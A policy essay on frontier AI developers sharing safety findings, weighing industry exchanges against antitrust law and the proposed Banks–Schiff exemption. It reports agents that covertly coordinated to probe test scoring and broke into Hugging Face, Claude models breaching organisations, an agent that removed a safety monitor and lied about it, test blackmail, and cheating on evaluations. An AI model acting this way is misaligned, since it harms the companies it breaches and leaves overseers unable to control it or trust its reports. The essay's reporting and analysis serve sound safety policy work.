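Frontier AI developers can use safety as a selling point more easily than airlines can. An airline gains little by telling passengers that its rival is more likely to crash, because the warning may just put them off flying. An AI developer can advertise a more reliable agent without scaring customers away from AI. Developers are in a similar position to airlines only when it comes to catastrophic risks.

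No American agency can close a frontier AI developer as readily as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant, so developers do not face the same threat. The FAA can encourage pilots to report by waiving penalties only because it has the power to impose them, so an AI regulator with few penalties could offer developers little incentive of this kind.

A bill introduced in November 2026 would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to study major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, and its reviews would not assign liability. It could supply investigations like the accident investigations the Commercial Aviation Safety Team used, but it could not require developers to apply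 the lessons.

Developers have legal protection for only some of their safety findings. A report on how intruders tried to steal a model's weights seems to fit the definition of a threat indicator in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and so may a report on an agent that broke into another company's systems. A report that a model cheats on its tests probably does not, because nobody is attacking a computer system. A developer that shares such a report may worry that a customer will later use it in court.

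AI developers differ most from these industries in how closely their safety findings are tied to product secrets. An airline can share the flight path of a bad landing without revealing its plans for next year, and a bank can describe a criminal's email without exposing its own secrets. An AI developer often cannot share a safety finding without also revealing something about its product. INPO's inspections would be especially hard to copy because they would bring a rival's engineers into a developer's offices. Developers would need independent inspectors, or an intermediary like the one drug companies used to pool toxicity data.

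The conditions therefore favour sharing information about thefts and attacks, where developers resemble the banks, much more than information about faults in their own models. Even for attacks, the cyber programme's experience suggests that developers should expect members to contribute before giving them full access, and should send enough context for the recipient to act. The small number of frontier developers would help, because each could see who was contributing nothing. It would also make the exchange fragile, because much of the information could be lost if one company left.

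## What AI developers now exchange

The main American AI developers have a channel for warning each other about attackers, as banks do. They have also tested each other's models, shared information about companies that copy their models, and published accounts of accidents caused by their own AI agents.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's director lists six members in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

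The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, and only members receive what the others share. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the scope as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The announcement sets out three categories of information.

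| Category | The Forum's examples | What rivals learn about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, and tampering with training data | A weakness that their own models may share |
| Threats | Possible attackers, and their methods | Little, except that somebody has attacked it |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | How far its models have got |

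In the third category, developers deliberately share facts about capability. This fits purpose-limited sharing if a member reports what its model can do but not how it was trained. Such reports, like OpenAI's warning about Astra, let rivals prepare for similar models but also show them who is ahead. In November 2026, Anthropic publicly disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on a family of encryption methods. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the attack does not threaten systems in use. A competitor could still infer that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of original work in cryptography.

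In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information in all three categories during the agreement's first year, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The word "repositories" suggests that members exchanged working examples, not just general descriptions. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

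According to the same update, the Forum's legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property. In practice, this lets members withhold their training methods. The update does not explain who decides whether a particular detail is intellectual property or a necessary part of a warning. Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain could at least take such a dispute to a joint committee.

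The update also does not state how many warnings members exchanged, which members sent them, or how many led someone to fix a model. No outside body appears to publish a count. Inspectors general found that almost all members of the federal cyber programme only received information, but nobody outside the Forum can tell whether its members share more. The six companies can presumably see who contributes, but they have little reason to embarrass each other in public.

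The agreement is also unclear about how far it covers faults caused by a developer's own training. The first category includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which could describe an agent that cheats on its tests. But nearly all the examples involve outsiders attacking or manipulating a model. A member could reasonably read the agreement as covering an intruder who tampers with its training data, but not a reward that it designed badly.

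On the available evidence, the Forum's members have followed the rule in the kinds of information they exchange. Outsiders cannot judge whether they share enough. The Forum plans to try the exchange with organisations outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

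The models differed most clearly in how they handled questions they might get wrong. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the best balance was probably in between.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models in its simulations. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. It also found some sycophancy in all the models, including its own, except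 o3.

This exchange fits the rule well. Each developer learned about faults in its own products from a competitor with different tests, and could start fixing them immediately. Neither had to hand over its model weights, its training data or a description of its methods. They didn't have to share their tests either, because each company ran its own. The relaxed safeguards revealed a little more than a paying customer would see.

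But the companies shared less than the rule would have allowed. They tested models that were already public, so customers had already been exposed to any faults the tests found. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Testing an unreleased model would give a more useful warning, but it would also show a competitor how good the next product is. The companies also warned against reading the results as a strict comparison, since each knew its own models much better than the other's.

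Anthropic and OpenAI remained rivals, and soon after the tests Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Zaremba said this had nothing to do with the evaluation. The episode suggests that two companies can share access for a narrow purpose while disputing another use of the same models. They have since negotiated over a similar arrangement, the one Mint described.

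### The exchange on adversarial distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information on adversarial distillation. They wanted to detect and stop attempts to copy their models and identify who was responsible. According to Hindustan Times, which carried the story, OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

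The developers had already made some of their suspicions public. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities in this way. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, and Google had reported a rise in attempts to extract its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

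Meserole argues that distillation is a safety problem because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire its abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it without a company watching for suspicious requests. Foreign governments could also use copied models in cyberattacks on the United States.

The commercial case is at least as strong. American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the developers billions of dollars in profit each year. A copy that kept every safeguard and sold for half the price would be no more dangerous than the original, but the original's developer would lose just as many customers and would surely still want to stop it. A copy without safeguards that was too awkward for ordinary customers to use would be dangerous but would cost the developer almost nothing. The April exchange presumably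 covers both, but the first kind of copy gives companies a stronger reason to take part.

The content of the exchange follows the rule, since a list of suspicious accounts reveals hardly anything about how the sender trains its models. But the rule would permit this exchange even if it had nothing to do with safety, and the companies benefit from it commercially, so it is weak evidence that developers will share safety findings without such a benefit. Even with this incentive, the companies have exchanged only a limited amount because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

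### Disclosure after the accidents of 2026

Accidents are harder for a developer to disclose, because it has to report its own failure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

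On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

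Any developer that runs many agents at once could use these findings to check whether its own agents had found a way to communicate, and to search its records for signs that they were investigating the scoring. It would not need to know how OpenAI had trained its agents. The figures did show rivals the scale on which OpenAI tests its agents, but the warning seems specific enough to justify disclosing that.

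OpenAI published more widely than the rule requires, since it could have warned only the developers running similar tests. But it was slow to release its full report, which came more than five weeks after it had identified its agents. A competitor might have run the same kind of test many times in those weeks. OpenAI could have privately warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum sooner, but whether it did is not public.

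GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, describes the investigations as voluntary and limited in scope, and argues that they left important questions unanswered. OpenAI had no general duty to share the lessons with its competitors. ITPro reports that when California later sued the company, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, and some of the incidents may have been minor. But if the number is roughly right, competitors received a detailed account of one failure and much less information about most of the others.

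On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents went back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. ITPro describes a wave of such admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website.

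The timing suggests that developers find it easier to admit a failure once a competitor has been blamed for a similar one, though Anthropic may have discovered the earlier incidents only when it reviewed its records that summer. If Anthropic knew about the April incident at the time, it could have told other developers that a badly configured test had let its agents reach real companies, without revealing any capability details. OpenAI might then have checked its own tests before July, though it is impossible to know whether this would have prevented the attack.

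When Anthropic eventually made its disclosure, it described its unsolvable hacking exercise clearly but its training changes only vaguely. This is close to how purpose-limited sharing would work.

OpenAI continued to report failures in October, when it disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GovAI points out that the public has also learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that the agents broke into. A developer has little to gain by hiding an accident that it expects somebody else to reveal, but it has no such reason to disclose a fault that nobody outside the company can see.

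### The safety talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a wider agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of Bloomberg's report. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate.

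Some coverage made the talks sound more advanced than they were. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) describes partnerships that had been active for several weeks but mentions no signed agreement. Lehane compared the partnerships to cooperation between competitors in aviation. But airlines pool records of particular incidents through an intermediary, while the three developers were mainly planning common standards.

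OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted a new organisation to set those standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan on the same day as Lehane's remarks. The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

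The most detailed account of the organisation's planned work is 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organisation would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, work out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and write rules for how developers report accidents.

The last task matters most for purpose-limited sharing. Common rules could require companies to report the conditions in which a failure appeared and to count failures in the same way. It is unclear whether competitors would receive the reports. The founders do not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, and some people in the industry worry that the standards could become a barrier to such companies. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would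 help, because companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations just to answer public concern.

There was no report of a launch by early December. Meanwhile, the developers made two broader promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most of it concerns each company's own controls and audits, but the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and good practices. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if they reassure companies about antitrust law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord has no legal force.

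The companies and the government met on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the AI accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* requires a company to share information with a competitor.

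Signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration, promise early warnings of serious cyber incidents and of incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Google and Meta had not when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration is not binding, and a law professor quoted by Global News expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up.

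So far, the September talks have produced less than the rule calls for. The companies have promised to agree on standards and to warn each other, but they have not publicly committed to sharing any specific kind of finding by a set date.

### OpenAI's capability figures and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI went further on its own in November, when it published a measure of how capable its models are. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, and a lower score means better predictions. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the formula is

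typical probability of the correct token = e^(−log-perplexity)

where "typical" means the geometric mean. The Vanguard USA gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The typical probability is then 37 percent for GPT-3.5 and 40 percent for GPT-4. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, a newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI expects more abilities of similar importance to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

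Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a score that none of them would go beyond until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the information even though doing so hurt its own interests.

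Competitors cannot yet do much with the figures except see how far OpenAI has progressed. OpenAI measured its models on text from its internal code, which other developers do not have. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its score. Suppose one model scores 0.76, and another predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 25 percent more tokens. The second model will score 0.76 ÷ 1.25, or about 0.61, and look much more capable than it is.

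Developers could correct for this by measuring the score per character, but they would still need a common set of texts that none had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one.

OpenAI therefore gave more than the rule required. It told competitors how far it had got before there was a shared limit that the information could help enforce, and without waiting for them to publish comparable figures. This is a mildly encouraging sign that developers will share without an immediate return, although OpenAI stood to gain if the figures persuaded its rivals to accept a limit.

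On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei calling this a substantial delay in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a careful firm benefits from showing its rival that it has slowed down, because the rival can then safely do the same. But the other developers had no agreement to slow down and could not easily verify Anthropic's delay, and any that wanted to overtake Anthropic now knew they had at least six weeks to do it.

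## What antitrust law allows

The fifth premise is that the law allows developers to share safety findings with one another. American antitrust law probably allows most technical warnings about attacks and faults. It is much stricter about companies discussing what they will release and when, and an agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal however good the reason for it. A warning about a dangerous capability can be partly a technical warning and partly a disclosure of release plans.

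### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long limited this to unreasonable restraints, because almost any business contract restrains trade to some degree. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer can lawfully decide on its own to delay a model, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

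Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means that once someone proves the companies agreed, the court does not ask whether the agreement did harm or had a good purpose. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and bare agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

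Courts give safety less weight here than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI developer defending an exchange of findings would therefore do better to argue that the exchange improves products, or that customers buy more from the industry when its agents do not leak customers' files.

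Antitrust penalties make company lawyers cautious. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences.

### Exchanges without an agreement on price

Competitors can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act just by exchanging information. In the 1960s, makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Although they had not agreed to charge the same price, the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1969 because a company that knew its rival's price tended to match it when it might otherwise have gone lower. The Court later explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that their legality depends largely on the industry and the information exchanged.

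Exchanging information carries more antitrust risk if the industry has few companies, or if the information is recent, attributed to a specific company and withheld from customers. A federal appeals court used similar factors in 2001 when it allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had shared data on employees' pay. Frontier developers already face higher risk because there are so few of them.

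If three developers tell each other that they won't release a new model before March, each can spend the extra time on testing. Each can also keep charging full price for its old model until then, without any agreement to do so.

Purpose-limited sharing reduces this risk because a rival seldom needs release dates, prices or production plans to avoid an accident. For example, a developer can warn others that an agent stops its log when the disk is nearly full without revealing any of these. A developer still has to check each message for both capability details and competitively sensitive information, because the two are not the same. A release date will not help a rival build a better model, but it is among the most dangerous facts to exchange under antitrust law.

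| Message to a rival | Does it help the rival build a better model? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| How intruders tried to steal a model | No | Low |
| When an agent switches off its log | Hardly | Low |
| The training method that fixed the fault | Yes | Moderate, if the companies stop competing to find better methods |
| An unreleased model has crossed a danger threshold | Not directly | Uncertain |
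| The release date of the next model | No | High |
| A proposal that both companies delay | No | Very high |

### Warnings that reveal a product

OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026 shows why antitrust law makes it difficult for developers to warn each other about dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI had sent the warning privately to Anthropic and Google, both companies would have learned that a much stronger competing model was coming, and might have changed their release plans or prices. OpenAI published the warning instead, which is usually safer legally because customers and smaller competitors get the news at the same time. Publication is less suitable if the warning would also help someone build a weapon.

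A developer can leave the model's name, score and planned release out of a warning, but it can't easily hide that the model exists, because the model's existence is what makes the warning urgent.

The usual legal precautions would make such a warning much less useful. Until 2023, the American agencies' guidelines for health care treated some exchanges of prices and wages as legally safe, and other industries followed them too. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, and none could account for more than a quarter of any figure. These conditions suit a survey of nurses' pay, but a three-month-old warning about an AI model may arrive after the model's release, and an average across five developers doesn't tell any of them what to fix.

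An intermediary could help by sending every developer the same test without explaining who had asked for it, though the others might guess.

### Two cases against carmakers

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust cases over technical cooperation on pollution. The American companies began working together on pollution control in 1953, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents in the field without royalties. In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of agreeing to install new equipment only on dates they all accepted, and of agreeing in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by other manufacturers, the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

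The carmakers settled that year without admitting the charges, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information on the subject.

Sharing the patents may have contributed to the delay, because a company that must give every invention to its rivals gains little by inventing first. This weaker incentive reduces danger in Gan's model of the AI race, but the carmakers were slowing down a safety technology. AI developers that had to share every safety method might likewise put less effort into finding new ones. Purpose-limited sharing partly avoids this problem because a developer can warn its rivals without giving them a safety method that also has commercial value.

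In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it revealed the cartel. Engineers from the companies met regularly between 2009 and 2014, and the companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also let each other know that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without price fixing or market division.

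The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening for refilling the tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop software to control the dose. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for incident reports or build a shared test, but agreeing not to make any model more secure than the common standard requires would be legally risky.

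European law is in some ways stricter than American law about exchanges of information between competitors. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and a single meeting can be enough to establish one. A company that receives a rival's plans without objecting may be liable even if it reveals nothing. Article 101 can still exempt a restriction that brings technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models.

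### Agreements on pace

A joint slowdown is much harder to defend than a warning. In an analysis of Amodei's September proposals, the law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a limit on output. If the court considered it a bare restriction, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. The firm contrasts such an agreement with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which is much easier to defend.

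Amodei suggested agreed checkpoints, under which a model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before its developer continued. He also suggested limits on computing power, training runs and using AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. The common limit on model scores that Pachocki proposed for OpenAI and its rivals has the same problem.

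It is unclear how a court would classify a checkpoint. If developers agreed only on the test, and each decided for itself how to respond to the result, the agreement would resemble an ordinary product standard. If they agreed to stop training until everyone had passed, the agreement would look more like a limit on output.

Companies can use even an ordinary safety standard to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit (pipe for electrical wiring) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, arguing that it was a fire hazard. They packed the standards meeting with about 230 recruits, and the proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued and won in the Supreme Court in 1988.

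Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

### What the agencies have said

The most useful official statement for AI developers is about cybersecurity. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, addressed companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing threat information with competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the agencies as saying that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

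The statement covers technical information such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it. A jailbreak report fits this description fairly well. But according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, the statement does not settle what developers may tell each other about capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

In 2000 the agencies also issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading AI developers would surely have exceeded that limit, so with the withdrawal they lost general reassurance more than any specific protection.

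aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and that the comment period closed in May. One submission recommended a 25 percent threshold for joint research, which would probably still be too low for the largest AI companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still revising the guidelines. They do not appear to have issued a replacement, or a statement on AI safety, by early December.

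A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of information on cybersecurity threats, and the 2014 statement relied on that reply. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

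Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. A group of developers could avoid that delay by asking once, before anything urgent comes up, about a standing arrangement with fixed categories of information and a list of forbidden subjects. The agencies can also choose to move faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health within seven days.

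Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to a plaintiff's actual losses if the companies notify the government. The act suits formal projects better than informal contact, such as a researcher phoning a competitor about a fault.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to protect some of these exchanges. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) applies to six kinds of risk:

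- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, evaluate, control or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
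- weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorised access, if this creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

An agent that disables its own log would probably qualify under the fourth heading. An agent that cheats on tests might also qualify, because cheating makes the agent harder to evaluate. Sycophancy and invented facts would usually not qualify under any heading.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks "in good faith for the exclusive purpose" of dealing with them. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve any other purpose. A recipient would have to use the information for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The bill would not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs.

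These conditions resemble purpose-limited sharing, but they restrict what the recipient does more than what the sender reveals. The bill also protects "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. It would let two developers exchange a whole training method if they did it only for security, which is more than either company would want to share.

The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI. The companies would first have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the notice would stay confidential. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay by showing that it was likely to increase the overall security risk. A good-faith delay would be harder to stop if its only harm was keeping prices high.

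If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. This could be difficult when they share information about distillation, which the bill's sponsors emphasise. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, justifies the bill mainly by Chinese distillation of American models. Developers want to stop distillation to protect their profits as well as national security, so a plaintiff could argue that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial.

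The proposal's progress through Congress is hard to follow. The separate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (WTFVote, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. Asianet Newsable relays a similar account from Bloomberg, which relied on one unnamed person.

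The Senate's defence bill then stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46. MeriTalk attributes this to Democratic objections over Iran and spending levels, which were unrelated to AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add chip export controls to the final version at the end of November. Congress had not passed a final bill by early December, and it was unclear whether the exemption was still included. If Congress leaves it out, S. 5105 will lapse when the current session ends in January, and its sponsors will have to start again.

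### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption point to conversations developers have avoided. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Yet the information they would need, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of use, reveals almost nothing about prices or future products. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, wrote the Just Security article. They argue that agency guidance would help but would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. They point out that Congress still needed to pass a law on cybersecurity sharing in 2015, a year after the agencies issued their statement.

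Current and former enforcers are mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing law can deal with dangerous products and contains no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

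Large AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They are asking for much more than permission to share warnings, and some critics suspect that they want protection from competition. The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

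The fear of exclusion also applies to warnings. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. If its warnings became necessary for selling a safe model, a smaller company could complain that the members had shut it out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, whose members shared news with each other and could block their local competitors from joining. Purpose-limited sharing gives members a reason to leave out a company that cannot use a warning, but no reason to leave out a company just because it is small or unwelcome.

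The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a November survey in which most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

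OpenAI's position weakens the case for an exemption, at least for now. Lehane, its policy chief, said in September that the company needed no waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His statement does not cover a joint slowdown, and it is limited evidence about the law because a company is unlikely to announce talks it thinks are illegal.

Both sides think existing law permits most technical exchanges, but they differ over whether company lawyers need an act of Congress to feel safe. They disagree less about sharing warnings than about agreeing to slow development. Guidance is probably enough for warnings that leave out commercial plans, but an agreement to slow down may well need legislation. It is hard to know how much sharing guidance or legislation would produce, since most members of the federal cyber programme contributed nothing even with an exemption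 in force. The Justice Department could help to answer this by reviewing one well-defined exchange, such as reports of agents that disable their monitors. If it approved the exchange and companies still shared few reports, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.

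## Publishing everything, sharing nothing, or reporting to outsiders

The sixth premise is that purpose-limited sharing does better than the alternatives. A developer that finds a fault in its model could instead publish everything it knows, keep the finding to itself, or report it to an evaluator or a government. None of these requires competitors to talk in private, so they mostly avoid the antitrust problem. Purpose-limited sharing therefore needs some other advantage to justify the legal risk.

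### Full publication

Publication lets people with no stake in a finding check it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional user in a test. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built a similar test before Anthropic had released its method and got notably different results. Scale AI's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes how Claude recognised the scenario as a test, even after the testers had changed all the names. Claude stopped mentioning this only after they added ordinary work emails and made the clues subtler. In Anthropic's version, the model could also operate a computer desktop, and every alternative to blackmail was described as impossible or already tried without success. Comparisons like this help show how much a finding depends on the setup. Fewer people could make them if the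 findings were shared only in a private exchange among six companies.

Publication also gives start-ups and universities the same access to findings as Google, so the complaint that sharing protects the largest companies doesn't apply. Gan's model of the AI race supports publishing capability findings too, because it implies that developers who did so would have little reason to race.

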